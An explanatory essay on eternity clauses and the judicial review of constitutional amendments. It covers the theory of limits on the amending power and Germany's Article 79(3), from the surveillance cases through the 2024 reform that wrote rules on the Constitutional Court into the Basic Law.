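# Unamendable constitutional provisions, judicial review of amendments and the capture of courts

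## What an unamendable provision is and what it needs in order to bind

An unamendable provision, or eternity clause, is a constitutional rule that the constitution's amendment procedure may not change, however large the majority in favour. These provisions commonly protect the republican form of government, basic rights, the federal structure or presidential term limits. In some countries judges enforce them by striking down amendments that violate them. Judges in India and elsewhere have inferred similar limits from constitutions that contain no such clause. Several governments have responded by changing the membership or powers of the courts.

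### Ordinary law, constitution and amendment

Most of what a legislature passes is ordinary law, such as tax rates and criminal codes. A simple majority can usually pass it, and the next majority can repeal it. A constitution ranks higher than ordinary law. *The Fundamentals of a Constitution* (Hedling, 2016) describes it as a body of basic laws and principles that organises the state and supplies the framework for all other legislation. An amendment is a formal change to the constitution's text. Once in force, it normally has the same rank as the rest of the constitution.

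Nearly all constitutions are harder to amend than ordinary laws, because they set the rules of political competition and officeholders have a motive to rewrite those rules. According to *Constitutional Amendment Procedures* (Böckenförde 2017), a guide for drafters from the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, officeholders are usually tempted to extend their tenure, marginalise the opposition, and cut back civil and political rights. Dieter Grimm, a former German constitutional judge quoted in the guide, argues that if politicians can change the framework as easily as they act within it, the two levels merge and the constitution loses its function.

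The most common safeguard is a supermajority, a required vote share above one half, usually three fifths or two thirds. Böckenförde considers the exact numbers somewhat arbitrary; the purpose is that a government normally falls short and has to negotiate with other parties. The difficulty of reaching the threshold also depends on whether it is a share of the votes cast or of all members. Suppose that in a chamber of 100 members, 60 vote for an amendment, 20 vote against and 20 abstain. The 60 are three quarters of the votes cast, but fewer than the 67 needed for two thirds of the membership. Around 40 per cent of constitutions also provide for referendums on at least some amendments, and a number of others, including Greece's, require a general election between the first vote and the last.

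A small model in *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* shows the effect of the threshold. Seven legislators stand at points 1 to 7 on a line of political opinion, and each opposes any change that moves a provision further from their own position. If revision takes six votes, every provision from point 2 to point 6 is safe, because moving it in either direction draws at least two objections. If revision takes five votes, only provisions from point 3 to point 5 are safe, because it then takes three objections to block a change.

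A high threshold protects a provision only if enough legislators disagree about changing it. If an election puts six of the seven legislators at point 6, they can move a provision from 3 to 6 under either rule. Drafters write unamendable provisions for cases like this, where the group that wants a change is large enough to meet the threshold.

### Rules beyond the reach of any majority

Some constitutions make certain provisions very hard to amend without making them unamendable. In South Africa, amending the founding values, such as human dignity and universal suffrage, requires three fourths of the National Assembly, while amending most of the text requires two thirds. In Mauritius, members of parliament can extend their own term beyond five years only by a unanimous vote followed by three fourths of the votes in a referendum. Böckenförde notes that such a strict requirement may amount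 to a ban in practice. The change remains legally possible, however, and a judge has no ground for declaring its content forbidden once it has the required votes.

An unamendable provision supplies that ground. The oldest one still in force is presumably in Norway's constitution of 1814, which bars amendments that contradict its "principles" or alter its "spirit". Article V of the US Constitution guarantees every state equal suffrage in the Senate unless that state consents to lose it, so even all the other states together cannot take it away. In France, after years of conflict with monarchists, the republicans added a sentence to the constitution in 1884 that barred any revision of the republican form of government. Article 89 of the present constitution contains the same ban, according to a fact sheet from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament.

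Some of these clauses are much more precise than others. It is easier to tell whether a state has lost its equal vote in the Senate than whether an amendment violates the "spirit" of a constitution. Smith (2011), in *Old and Protected?*, argues that the meaning of that "spirit" in Norway has changed as other parts of the text have changed. The framers of 1814 may have considered a strong monarchy one of their principles, but later amendments reduced the king's role so far that the principle may no longer have the same protection.

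Clauses of this kind were once a minority taste. The constitutional scholar Yaniv Roznai (2017), in *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability*, counted them by period:

| Period | Share of constitutions with unamendable provisions |
|---|---|
| 1789–1944 | 17% |
| 1945–1988 | 27% |
| 1989–2013 | 53% |

The figures for the two later periods are shares of the constitutions enacted in those years, not counts of the countries that have such a clause. Böckenförde put that count at more than 70 in 2017. The clauses protect a wide range of things, including national unity in Indonesia, the multiparty system in Romania, basic human rights in Germany and presidential term limits in Honduras. Many were adopted after a dictatorship or civil conflict to prevent its return. Others secure a bargain, as when one side accepts decentralisation only if the unity of the state is made unamendable.

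An implied limit on amendment is one that judges infer from the constitution although no clause states it. The best-known example is the "basic structure" doctrine, which India's Supreme Court developed. International IDEA's *The constitutional regulation of the power of courts* reports that Peru's Constitutional Court had to decide in 2021 whether judges could enforce limits on the content of amendments, although the constitution had neither unamendable provisions nor an explicit mandate to review amendments. Kenyan courts faced a similar question for the first time under their 2010 constitution.

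Both kinds of limit raise Roznai's question of how the content of an amendment can be unconstitutional when the purpose of an amendment is to change the constitution. The usual answer is to distinguish the amending power, which a constitution grants and can therefore restrict, from constituent power, the power to make a new constitution.

### Enforced clauses and declared ones

In many countries a constitutional court decides such disputes. *The Nordic Supreme Courts as Constitutional Courts* (Bårdsen, 2015) lists the typical work of these courts: reviewing proposed legislation, settling conflicts of competence between levels of government, deciding election disputes, giving opinions on constitutional questions and hearing constitutional complaints. The Nordic countries have no separate constitutional court. Their ordinary supreme courts set aside a statute, or interpret it narrowly, when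 it conflicts with the constitution.

Judges can review an amendment in two ways. In procedural review, they examine whether it was passed correctly, such as whether enough members voted for it, whether the required interval elapsed and whether the referendum took place. In substantive review, they examine whether the constitution permits its content. An amendment abolishing elections could satisfy every procedural rule and still fail substantive review if a written or implied limit protects elections. The political scientist Michael Hein collected 153 decisions on the constitutionality of amendments that European constitutional and supreme courts issued between 1945 and 2016.

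According to Roznai, courts in India, the Czech Republic, Turkey and Brazil may invalidate an amendment for its content. In other countries, most clearly France, the clause is in the text but no court enforces it. In March 2003 a group of senators asked France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, to review an amendment on decentralisation that the two houses had just approved in joint session. In *Révision constitutionnelle relative à l'organisation décentralisée de la République* (2003), the court held that neither Article 89 nor any other provision gave it the power to rule on a revision of the constitution. It had also refused in 1962 and 1992, as Baranger recounts in *The Language of Eternity* (2017). The ban on restoring the monarchy is valid law in France, but no court has the authority to enforce it if parliament ignores it.

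Norwegian lawyers reach much the same result by a different argument. When judges strike down a statute, politicians can still respond by amending the constitution, but when judges strike down an amendment, the judges have the last word on what the constitution means. Smith reports a widely held view in Norway that judges should therefore not intervene. Smith still assesses the clause fairly favourably, if it is seen as having helped the constitution develop smoothly over two centuries. A clause that no court enforces may still influence politicians who care about staying within it, but it is of little use against those who don't.

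### Four conditions

Against a majority determined to cross it, a limit binds only if all of these hold:

1. The limit exists in law, whether drafters wrote it down or judges inferred it.
2. A court has jurisdiction to apply it to amendments. In France this condition fails.
3. The judges are willing to apply it. Turkey shows how this can change while the text stays in place. Özbudun (2019), in *Judicial Review of Constitutional Amendments in Turkey*, describes a court that annulled several amendments for violating unamendable provisions and more recently turned to self-restraint, a shift Özbudun links to the regime's drift towards competitive authoritarianism, in which elections continue on unfair terms.
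4. Officials obey the ruling. Judges do not run elections or command the police, and they depend on the people who do.

### A party with two thirds of the seats

A hypothetical republic's constitution limits presidents to two terms and declares that limit unamendable. An amendment needs 100 votes in the 150-seat parliament, and the president's party holds exactly 100 seats. The president's second term ends in eighteen months. A nine-judge constitutional court can review the content of amendments.

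Without the unamendable clause, the party would vote to abolish the term limit, and the 50 opposition members could not block it. With the clause, the opposition can challenge the amendment in court. If at least five judges annul it and the election commission then refuses to register the president for a third term, the party loses. That outcome needs all four conditions, and the party can try to prevent each from being met.

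A party that wants to remove an unamendable term limit can start with the clause that protects it. Roznai (2014) observes that most unamendable provisions do not protect themselves, and that in practice politicians can amend them. The party could repeal the protecting clause in one vote and the term limit in the next, a manoeuvre known as two-step amendment. It could also present an entirely new constitution, and Smith finds it less than clear that even Norway's clause rules that out. The court may still treat either move as a breach of the original limit, so success depends on the judges.

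The party can also use its 100 votes to take away the court's power to review amendments, which is called jurisdiction stripping. The unamendable clause in this example covers only term limits, and its wording does not protect the court. Some real constitutions do include such protection. Portugal's list of protected matters includes judicial review and the independence of the courts, and Romania's includes judicial independence. Even then, the judges would have to annul the amendment that takes away their power to annul amendments, and officials would have to accept that the judges still had that power when they used it.

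A less conspicuous option is to change who sits on the court and leave its powers alone. Suppose seven of the nine judges would strike down the amendment. If ordinary law fixes the size of the court and parliament elects its members by simple majority, the party can create six new seats and fill them with supporters. Together with the two sympathetic judges, they make a majority of eight out of fifteen. This is called court packing, and here it takes 76 votes in parliament, while an amendment takes 100. The unamendable clause remains in the constitution unchanged, but the new majority on the court rules that the amendment does not violate it.

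Suppose instead that the court stays independent and annuls the amendment. The election commission must then keep the president's name off the ballot. If its members owe their posts to the party and print the name anyway, the ruling changes nothing unless other officials or voters refuse to go along.

The party needs only one of these routes to succeed, but the clause still makes the term limit harder to remove. Each manoeuvre takes time, and the president has eighteen months. A single defector among the 100 would defeat the two-step amendment or the jurisdiction stripping, though not the court packing. If the constitution requires an election between two votes on an amendment, the party could lose its two-thirds majority before the second vote. An attack on the court may also alarm people who would have paid little attention to a vote on term limits.

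Recent experience gives reason to doubt that those costs matter much. When Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary was using constitutional change to entrench itself, some observers hoped that the Constitutional Court would begin reviewing the content of amendments and so prevent, delay or at least expose the entrenchment. *Eternity Clauses and Electoral Democracy* (2024) describes that hope as "swiftly dashed", and is sceptical that unamendability is the answer to democratic decline, partly because those in power can turn eternity clauses to their own use. An unamendable provision matters when a government has the votes to amend the constitution, since an ordinary supermajority rule already stops one that doesn't. But a government with that many votes can often reshape the court that enforces the provision, and it is unclear whether the provision then adds any protection.

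## The argument that the power to amend is limited

A later rule normally displaces an earlier one of the same rank, so even a clause that lists unamendable matters ought to give way to an amendment that contradicts it. A judge who annuls the amendment needs a reason for the earlier rule to prevail. The best-developed one builds on the distinction between constituent power and the amending power, and is an argument from delegation:

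1. The people hold constituent power, and existing law does not bind them when they use it.
2. The constitution they make delegates a lesser power, the amending power, to a parliament or some other body.
3. A delegate may not destroy the instrument from which its authority comes.
4. An amendment that destroys the constitution, or the principles on which it rests, is therefore void.

### From Sieyès to Roznai

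The argument starts with Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès, a pamphleteer of the French Revolution. In *What Is the Third Estate?* he distinguished constituent power from the constituted powers it creates, such as legislatures. He wrote that the nation "exists prior to everything" (in the translation Roznai quotes), and he thought it ridiculous that procedures meant for the nation's agents could confine the nation itself.

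The amending power fits neither category well. Like a legislature, it exists only because a constitution creates it, yet it makes constitutional law, as the people do. During the debates on the French constitution of 1791, Antoine Barnave argued that a constitution can restrict partial change but cannot control its own total replacement, because that power belongs to the nation.

The German jurist Carl Schmitt distinguished the constitution, meaning a country's fundamental political decisions, from "constitutional laws", meaning the individual provisions. He argued that the amendment procedure covers only the provisions, so it cannot abolish the right to vote or turn a president into a monarch. He considered constituent power a political fact, and thought a king or an aristocracy could hold it, not only a people.

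Roznai keeps the distinction but reserves constituent power for the people, and describes the amending body as their agent or trustee. This answers the puzzle about rank, because a provision that the people made outranks one that their agent made, whichever came first, just as a constitution outranks a statute. Roznai derives three implied limits from this view. The agent may not destroy the constitution. It may not remove the constitution's basic principles, since what remained would be a different constitution. It must also act in good faith, so putting an ordinary law into the constitution merely to shield it from the courts is suspect. Judges in India and Colombia have adopted versions of this reasoning.

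The weak step in the argument is the inference from delegation to limits, because people who delegate a power do not necessarily hold part of it back. Under what the legal scholar Kemal Gözler calls the formal theory, the amending power differs from constituent power only in having to follow a procedure, so a parliament that followed it could lawfully rewrite every article. Roznai replies that an agent always ranks below the principal, and that even a delegation with no stated limits has an objective, in this case to amend the constitution and not replace it. The point about rank does little to establish limits, because an agent with full authority to sell a house still ranks below the owner. The argument therefore depends on the claim about the objective, which logic alone cannot establish. Pardo-Álvarez (2025), in *The inconsistencies of the doctrine of unconstitutional constitutional amendments*,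 observes that a constitution's silence about limits could equally express a decision to leave everything open to change.

### Whether the people can act outside procedure

In Sieyès's theory the nation needs no procedure, but an actual population cannot decide anything until somebody settles who may vote, on what text, and how to count the votes. Whoever settles this has already constrained the supposedly unlimited power. Roznai concedes much of this, accepting that constituent power needs some form of representation and that many constitutions emerged under foreign occupation, as in Japan after 1945, or under rules fixed beforehand, as in South Africa. He therefore calls the power "primary" rather than "original". This is sensible, but it leaves lawyers to decide afterwards which processes were popular enough to count as the people's own act.

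Chile is an example of how much can depend on that decision. Its military regime imposed a constitution in 1980 after a plebiscite held without electoral registers. Politicians then made it more democratic through more than seventy amendments, which among other things abolished the unelected seats in the Senate. Pardo-Álvarez asks who delegated the power to make those changes. If the regime's choices count as the constitution's foundations, a court applying the delegation argument should have defended them against the reformers. If they don't, because the people never made them, the limits on amendment come from democratic principle, and the idea of delegation does not help justify them. A further amendment in 2023 fixed in advance several principles that any replacement constitution would have to respect, which on the delegation argument means that the people's agents were giving instructions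 to the people.

### Amendments that the voters approve

It is harder to describe voters in a referendum as delegates than a parliament that amends a constitution. In 1962 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, wanted voters to elect the president directly. Article 89 of the constitution requires both houses to pass a revision in identical terms before it goes to the people. De Gaulle bypassed parliament by using Article 11, which lets the president put certain bills to a referendum, and won. The president of the Senate asked the Conseil constitutionnel to review the result. It replied that it could review laws passed by parliament but not those adopted by the people in a referendum, which are "the direct expression of national sovereignty".

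If that description is right, the voters in 1962 were acting as the principal and no agent had exceeded its powers, which casts doubt on whether any limit applies to referendums. The refusal of 2003 cannot rest on the same ground, because parliament itself had approved that revision. The Conseil constitutionnel found only that it lacked jurisdiction, so its decision leaves open whether parliament's power to amend is limited.

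Defenders of the delegation argument can reply that voters who answer yes or no to somebody else's question are still acting within the constitution's procedures. Roznai (2017), in *Amendment Power, Constituent Power, and Popular Sovereignty*, makes the limits on amendment depend on how far the procedure involves the people. This reply also appeals to purpose, and it is reasonable because a referendum that a president calls at short notice is a poor substitute for long public deliberation. But it replaces a clear line with a matter of degree, which judges would have to assess case by case.

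The question remains unsettled in France. *Rapport sur la proposition de loi constitutionnelle visant à protéger la Constitution* (Josende, 2025), a report for the Senate's law committee, examined a proposal to state expressly that the constitution can be revised only through Article 89. Its sponsors were responding to the Rassemblement national's plan to use Article 11 to write "national priority" into the constitution if it wins the presidency. Most French legal scholars already consider Article 89 the only lawful route, but Josende called the proposed text a "paper barrier" because no court would enforce it. The committee declined to adopt it. The constitutional court may be able to intervene before the vote. According to a bill tabled in the Assemblée nationale, the court has since 2000 reviewed acts that prepare a referendum, including the decree that calls the voters to the polls. The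 1962 reasoning does not obviously prevent this, since the people have not yet voted at that stage.

### From a limit to a judge

Even if some amendments are void, courts do not necessarily have the power to declare them so. Acar, in *On Yaniv Roznai's Theory of Substantive Unamendability*, treats whether limits exist and whether courts may enforce them as separate questions. Schmitt accepted that the amending power is limited but rejected courts as the guardian of the constitution, preferring the popularly elected president of the Reich.

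Pardo-Álvarez adds an objection that would hold even if judges had perfect democratic credentials, which is that a constitutional court is also a delegate. Roznai denies that the amending body may create new unamendable rules, because a delegate cannot define the scope of its own authority, yet he allows a court to infer unamendable rules that nobody wrote. He defends judicial enforcement as a way of keeping the people's power separate from their agent's, with the people always free to overrule the judges by making a new constitution. This is a practical case for having some body enforce the limits, but the argument's premises are equally consistent with a parliament that enforces them on itself, or with a guardian of the kind Schmitt proposed, however unattractive those alternatives may be.

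### Clauses that govern their own change

The conflict between text and purpose is sharpest in two-step amendment, which repeals the clause protecting a provision and then the provision itself. Some lawyers accept this wherever the protecting clause does not forbid its own removal. Others would allow both repeals in a single vote, since the outcome is the same. Roznai rejects both methods as a "fraud upon the constitution" and reads every protecting clause as implicitly protecting itself.

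Lawyers who would allow an unamendable clause to be repealed, and the rule it protects to be changed afterwards, have the stronger logical argument, because a ban on changing one rule does not entail a ban on changing another. Roznai argues from the clause's purpose that it would be almost meaningless if it were so easy to remove, but also lists what a removable clause would still achieve, including an additional procedural hurdle, public debate and some hesitation among politicians. The strict reading, under which the clause implicitly protects itself, also has a problem. Portugal's 1976 constitution made collective ownership of the means of production unamendable, and a 1989 amendment deleted that item from the list of unamendable provisions. Nobody asked the constitutional court to review the amendment. On the strict reading, the deletion was void, and Portugal needed a new exercise of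 constituent power to remove the commitment to collective ownership.

Drafters can close the gap by writing a clause that expressly covers itself. This leads to a puzzle that the Danish jurist Alf Ross posed about any rule that governs its own change. Suber, in *Self-Application*, simplifies it by imagining an amending clause under which an amendment is valid if and only if it meets a certain condition. Let the condition be a two-thirds vote, and suppose that parliament uses it to substitute a new clause requiring three quarters:

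- The new clause is valid only because the old one authorised it.
- Under the old clause, a two-thirds vote is enough for a valid amendment.
- Under the new clause, a two-thirds vote is not enough.

The new clause thus contradicts the rule that makes it valid. A conclusion cannot logically follow from a consistent premise that it contradicts, so Ross held that an amending clause cannot lawfully authorise its own replacement. Clark's *Self-Amendment Paradox* summarises a further argument by Ross. An article on amending the constitution refers partly to itself, because it belongs to the constitution, and Ross thought that this self-reference makes that part of the article meaningless.

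Ross avoided the conclusion that amending clauses must last for ever by supposing an unwritten, unchangeable rule above the written one. Suber's *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change* questions Ross's premise that legal change is a logical deduction. On a rival model, a new rule becomes law because people accept it as law. Practice supports the rival model. In 2022 Chile amended its constitution to lower the threshold for amendments to four sevenths, from three fifths for most chapters and two thirds for others, and its constitutional court did not annul the change.

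Ross's puzzle would limit the power to amend by logic alone, but the limit would cover only the amending clause, so a parliament could still abolish elections. His argument about self-reference would even weaken unamendable provisions, since a clause that forbids its own repeal also refers to itself. The legal theorist Hans Kelsen, by contrast, held that a rule can forbid its own repeal but can still lose its validity if it stops being effective.

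### Elections, monarchy and slavery

The delegation argument applies most easily to an amendment that abolishes elections. The people use elections to replace their agents, so an agent who abolishes them has taken over the principal's position. Even Pardo-Álvarez considers a ban on amendments that disable the people's political agency consistent with popular constituent power. Under the formal theory, the amendment is still allowed if it gets the required votes. The American writer James McClellan took a similar view of the US Constitution, arguing that its amendment procedure lets the people "make fools of themselves" and abolish their form of government. Roznai agrees that the people may do this, but only by making a new constitution.

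Replacing a monarchy with a republic is a harder case. Schmitt held that an amendment could not turn a state based on the monarchical principle into one based on the people's constituent power. Under Roznai's theory, the answer seems to depend on the monarchy's origin. If the people chose monarchy as a basic principle of their constitution, an amendment cannot remove it, even with overwhelming support, and they must make a new constitution. If a king granted the constitution, the people never delegated anything, and it is unclear what the limit would protect. Few democrats would want a court to preserve the monarchy in either case. A judge who allows the change because a republic is more democratic is applying a theory of democracy, as Pardo-Álvarez argues, and no longer needs the delegation argument.

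The Corwin Amendment, proposed in the United States in 1861, would have permanently barred Congress from abolishing slavery in the states, but too few states ratified it. Roznai thinks a later amendment could have repealed it had it taken effect, because the amending power cannot bind itself. The ban and its repeal would have come from the same authority, so the later rule would have prevailed. The same reasoning makes France's republican clause of 1884 repealable, since it too entered the constitution by amendment.

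This gives the right result for a reason unrelated to slavery, because the delegation argument depends on who made a clause rather than what it protects. If the same words had been in the original constitution, the argument would have protected them, and abolition would have required a new constitution. Ohio in 1802 and Indiana in 1816 adopted the opposite kind of clause, which forbade any change that would introduce slavery. Both states dropped these clauses in new constitutions in 1851 (Dinan 2020, *The Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendment Doctrine in the American States*).

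### How far American courts have gone

The US Supreme Court heard challenges to the content of the Eighteenth Amendment, on alcohol prohibition, in 1920 and of the Nineteenth, on women's suffrage, in 1922, but it has never struck down a federal amendment. The fifty current state constitutions had acquired 7,683 amendments by 2019, and litigants regularly challenge state amendments in state courts. Dinan found that up to 2020 no state court had annulled an amendment for violating an implied limit on content.

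State judges do annul amendments, and Dinan sorts their grounds into four groups:

| Ground | Example |
|---|---|
| Conflict with federal law | Colorado's 1992 ban on local laws protecting gay people from discrimination |
| Misleading ballot language | A Florida death penalty amendment that 72.8% of voters had approved, annulled in 2000 |
| Faulty procedure | Iowa's 1882 prohibition amendment, whose full text the house journal omitted |
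| Wrong route for a change of this kind | Part of a California crime measure, annulled in 1990 |

The California ruling drew a distinction close to Schmitt's. The state's constitution lets citizens initiate an "amendment" but not a "revision", and the court held that tying defendants' rights to the federal minimum was far-reaching enough to be a revision. The change could still be made through the legislature or a convention, whereas a true limit on content would bar it by any route.

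A few judges have gone further in words. In 1851 the Arkansas Supreme Court held that the legislature could not amend the state's declaration of rights, which the constitution called "inviolate", and that only a convention could. Arkansas legislators could then amend the constitution without a popular vote, so the court was in effect distinguishing the legislature, as agent, from the people, as principal. Later courts rejected that reading of "inviolate". In 1936 Alabama's court said that a majority could not use an amendment to suspend the constitution temporarily, but it did not annul the amendment before it. In 1955 the same court considered a clause that forbade changing the basis of legislative representation "by constitutional amendment". Four of the seven justices concluded that an amendment could change the clause itself, which is the reasoning behind two-step amendment.

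Dinan attributes this restraint partly to voters, who must approve amendments in every state except Delaware. Many contested amendments also reverse a court's earlier ruling, for example on the death penalty or same-sex marriage, and a judge who annulled one would be defending the court's interpretation against the electorate. Dinan acknowledges that some judges who rule on procedural grounds may object to an amendment's content, so the record may understate judges' willingness to annul amendments because of their content. The record also contains few amendments that extend an executive's power or weaken a court, the kinds that often lead courts abroad to make such rulings.

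## Germany's written eternity clause, Article 79(3)

German judges do not have to infer a limit on amendment, because their constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, states one. An amendment needs two thirds of the members of the Bundestag, the elected chamber, and two thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments. In the English text of the Bundestag's *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (2012), Article 79(3) puts three matters beyond the reach of even those majorities:

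- the division of the federation into states
- the states' participation, in principle, in making federal law
- the principles laid down in Articles 1 and 20

Article 1 declares human dignity inviolable and binds all public authority to the basic rights. Article 20 makes Germany a democratic and social federal state, derives public authority from the people, and binds parliament to the constitution, and officials and judges to the law. The clause refers to Articles 1 and 20, not to the articles between them, which include free speech, property and the privacy of the home. An amendment may therefore restrict these rights if it leaves intact the part of each that follows from human dignity. The clause also guarantees that there will be states, but not that any particular state will survive, and three merged into Baden-Württemberg in 1952.

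Article 79(3) does not expressly protect itself from amendment. The drafters could have copied Hesse, whose 1946 constitution has an eternity clause that expressly forbids its own amendment. Most German constitutional lawyers still hold that a two-step amendment, which would first remove Article 79(3) and then change the principles it protects, would be void, and no parliament has tried one.

The Federal Constitutional Court, which Article 79(3) does not mention, gets its jurisdiction from other articles of the Basic Law. These let the federal government, a state government or a quarter of the Bundestag's members ask the court to review federal law, and let individuals complain that public authority has violated their rights. An act that amends the Basic Law is federal law, so the judges review its content, which their French counterparts refuse to do.

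### The drafters and the example of 1933

The drafters of 1948–49 meant to stop anyone from taking power by legally amending the constitution, as Hitler is usually said to have done with the Weimar constitution. But the events of 1933 were less legal than that account suggests.

The dismantling of the Weimar constitution began with a presidential emergency decree, not an amendment, that suspended basic rights on 28 February 1933. The Enabling Act of 24 March then allowed the cabinet to make laws, including laws that departed from the constitution. The act needed a two-thirds majority, and the Reichstag passed it by 444 votes to 94. By then the police had arrested the Communist deputies and some of the Social Democrats or driven them into hiding, and stormtroopers stood in the hall. In the chamber of the states, several delegations took instructions from commissioners whom Hitler's government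 had installed. The act itself protected some matters, including the president's powers and the chamber of the states. But the regime abolished that chamber in February 1934 and absorbed the presidency in August, after a one-party Reichstag had authorised the cabinet to make new constitutional law.

An eternity clause would have made the Enabling Act formally void. That might have mattered, because most Weimar lawyers thought an amendment could have any content, and officials and judges who cooperated could tell themselves they were obeying the law. But no court had clear jurisdiction to annul an amendment, and it is hard to see who would have enforced such a ruling in March 1933.

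In August 1948, a convention of experts at Herrenchiemsee proposed to bar amendments that would abolish the free and democratic order. The editorial committee of the Parliamentary Council, the assembly that wrote the Basic Law, explained that such a clause could not prevent a revolution but would stop revolutionaries from presenting it as legal. Article 79(1), though less famous, addresses the problem of the Enabling Act more directly. It requires every amendment to change the constitution's text expressly, whereas the Enabling Act left the Weimar text unchanged and let the cabinet ignore it. Article 79(3)'s two protections for the states owe more to the politics of 1948, when the western Allies had demanded a federal constitution and the state governments were helping to shape it.

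### Wiretapping without notice

The emergency legislation of 1968 was the clause's first big test. As the magazine Jungle World explains, a new version of Article 10 allowed the state to intercept post and telephone calls without telling the person affected, and replaced access to the courts with review by a special body. The state government of Hesse and several individuals argued that this violated Article 79(3).

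On 15 December 1970 the court upheld the amendment by five votes to three. The majority read the eternity clause as an exception, meant to stop anyone from abolishing the constitutional order by formally legal means. In their view, an amendment does not "affect" a principle if parliament respects it in general and departs from it only in special situations, for evidently appropriate reasons. They held that secret surveillance would violate dignity only if it expressed contempt for the person, and that another body could replace the courts if its review was equally independent and effective. They also read into the amendment a duty to notify people of the surveillance once notification no longer endangered its purpose, and annulled the part of the statute that ruled out notification.

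The three dissenters, Geller, von Schlabrendorff and Rupp (1970), considered the amendment void. They argued that its wording plainly allowed the state never to notify anyone, so the majority had upheld a different text from the one parliament passed. Judges often save an ordinary statute by choosing a reading that fits the constitution, but the dissenters thought they should not do this when deciding whether a constitutional amendment was itself valid. They also held that the state treats people as objects when it disposes of their rights in secret and without a court, even with good intentions. According to Jungle World, they were the first judges to use a new right to publish a dissent.

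The European Court of Human Rights (1978) later found that the same surveillance law did not violate the European Convention, so the result was defensible. The majority's test is more worrying, because almost any government that weakens a principle will describe the situation as special and its reasons as appropriate.

### Microphones in the home

In 1998 parliament amended Article 13, on the inviolability of the home, to let investigators bug homes where they believed a suspect was. Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger, who had resigned as justice minister over the plan, was among those who challenged the amendment.

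In the judgment known as *Großer Lauschangriff* (2004), the court again upheld the amendment. It held that the only measure for an amendment restricting a basic right is the right's dignity content. A separate rule that no law may touch the essence of a basic right binds parliament when it legislates but not when it amends the constitution. From human dignity the judges then derived a core of private life that the state may not enter, however serious the crime, and drew out detailed consequences:

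- Investigators may not listen to someone who is alone or with close family or other confidants, unless there are concrete signs that the talk will be about crimes.
- If they record such a conversation anyway, they must stop, delete the recording and make no use of it.
- Bugging is permissible only for offences with a maximum sentence above five years.

Measured against these standards, most of the challenged rules in the code of criminal procedure failed, and parliament rewrote them in 2005.

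Two of the eight judges, Renate Jaeger and Christine Hohmann-Dennhardt, would have annulled the amendment itself. Like the dissenters of 1970, they objected that the majority had upheld an unconstitutional text by adding limits that parliament had left out. They warned that resisting the beginnings of such a development was no longer enough, because its bitter end was already in view.

The complainants still got most of what an annulment would have given them. But the protection now rests on limits set by case law, while the text of Article 13 still permits more than the court does. Judges with different views could drop those limits without a constitutional amendment. If the court had annulled the amendment, a government that wanted the power back would have needed another two-thirds majority.

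### A limit on European integration

On 30 June 2009 the court applied Article 79(3) to the Treaty of Lisbon, which widened the European Union's powers. Since 1992, Article 23 of the Basic Law has required transfers of power to the Union to respect the eternity clause. The complainants argued that a vote for the Bundestag would mean little if the Bundestag had little left to decide. The court accepted that voters could bring this claim, which made the clause easier to enforce.

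All eight judges agreed on the result and seven on the reasoning. The court held that the treaty was compatible with the Basic Law, but that the accompanying statute gave parliament too small a role in later extensions of European power, so Germany could not ratify the treaty until parliament had replaced the statute. The court also held that no amendment could merge Germany into a European federal state, because only the people could decide that by adopting a new constitution. This is close to Roznai's view of who may remove a constitution's foundations. The judges left open whether even the people would remain bound by human dignity, freedom and equality if they made the new constitution in legal continuity with the old.

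The judgment also named areas in which Germany must keep substantial room to decide, including criminal law, the use of military force and the budget. None of them appears in Article 79(3). Judges still have to infer most of what a word like "democratic" protects, although a written clause may be easier to defend than an implied limit.

### What the clause does if no amendment has fallen

The court has never annulled an amendment for violating Article 79(3). Besides the surveillance cases, in 1991 it upheld an amendment on expropriations in the former Soviet zone, in 1996 one that restricted the right to asylum, and in 2024 one that excludes parties hostile to the constitution from public funding.

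The judges have mostly used the clause to correct accompanying statutes while letting the main measure stand, as they did in 1970, 2004 and 2009. The clause may also influence how politicians write amendments. Article 13 is unusually detailed for a constitution. It makes bugging a last resort, requires a time limit and an order from three judges, and obliges the government to report to parliament every year. The drafters knew that constitutional complaints would follow, and such safeguards make an amendment easier to defend in court. But bargaining explains the safeguards at least as well, because the government needed votes from the opposition Social Democrats to reach a two-thirds majority.

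The clean record is weak evidence of deterrence because no majority since 1949 has tried to abolish elections or subdue the court. Nobody knows whether the clause would stop one that did. Until recently, such a majority would not have needed an amendment to subdue the court, because most of the rules about its judges were in an ordinary statute.

### The amendment of December 2024

The Herrenchiemsee experts had wanted the constitution to settle only the most important details of the new court. In *Sachverständigen-Stellungnahme*, an opinion for the German bar association, Ulrich Karpenstein (2024) traces warnings about the gap this left back to the 1960s. In 1982 Brun-Otto Bryde, later a constitutional judge, argued that changes to the court's statute could do more fundamental damage than some amendments the eternity clause forbids. The destruction of judicial independence in Poland and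 Hungary eventually persuaded the main parties to act.

The Social Democrats, Christian Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats introduced the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Grundgesetzes (Artikel 93 und 94)* (2024) in September. It moved existing rules from the statute into the Basic Law, mostly without altering them:

| Rule now in the Basic Law | Article | What a simple majority could have tried before |
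|---|---|---|
| Two senates (panels) of eight judges each | 93(2) | Adding seats or a third senate |
| Each chamber of parliament elects half of each senate | 93(2) | Filling one senate entirely from one chamber |
| One term of twelve years, ending at 68 at the latest; judges stay until a successor takes over | 93(3) | Shortening terms, or allowing re-election to reward loyal judges |
| The court adopts its own rules of procedure | 93(4) | Dictating its internal business |
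| Rulings bind all constitutional bodies, courts and authorities | 94(4) | Loosening the duty to obey |

The Bundestag passed the bill on 19 December 2024, three days after Chancellor Olaf Scholz lost a confidence vote. The Swiss Times' *Reform of the German Constitutional Court adopted* (2024) reports 600 votes in favour and 69 against. The bill needed 489 votes, two-thirds of the Bundestag's 733 members. The Bundesrat consented the next day.

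The most important change is the fixed number of judges. The party in the earlier example packed its court through ordinary law, but in Germany it would now need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to do so. Procedural autonomy matters less. Karpenstein doubts that it would make much difference in an emergency, because governments elsewhere crippled their courts through ordinary procedural laws, which the Bundestag may still pass.

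Some critics feared that the clause on binding force would oblige everyone to obey a court that extremists had captured. Karpenstein replies that the rulings were binding already and that the court can always correct itself. That is true, but the judges on a captured court would have little wish to correct its rulings, and their guaranteed twelve-year terms would make them harder to remove.

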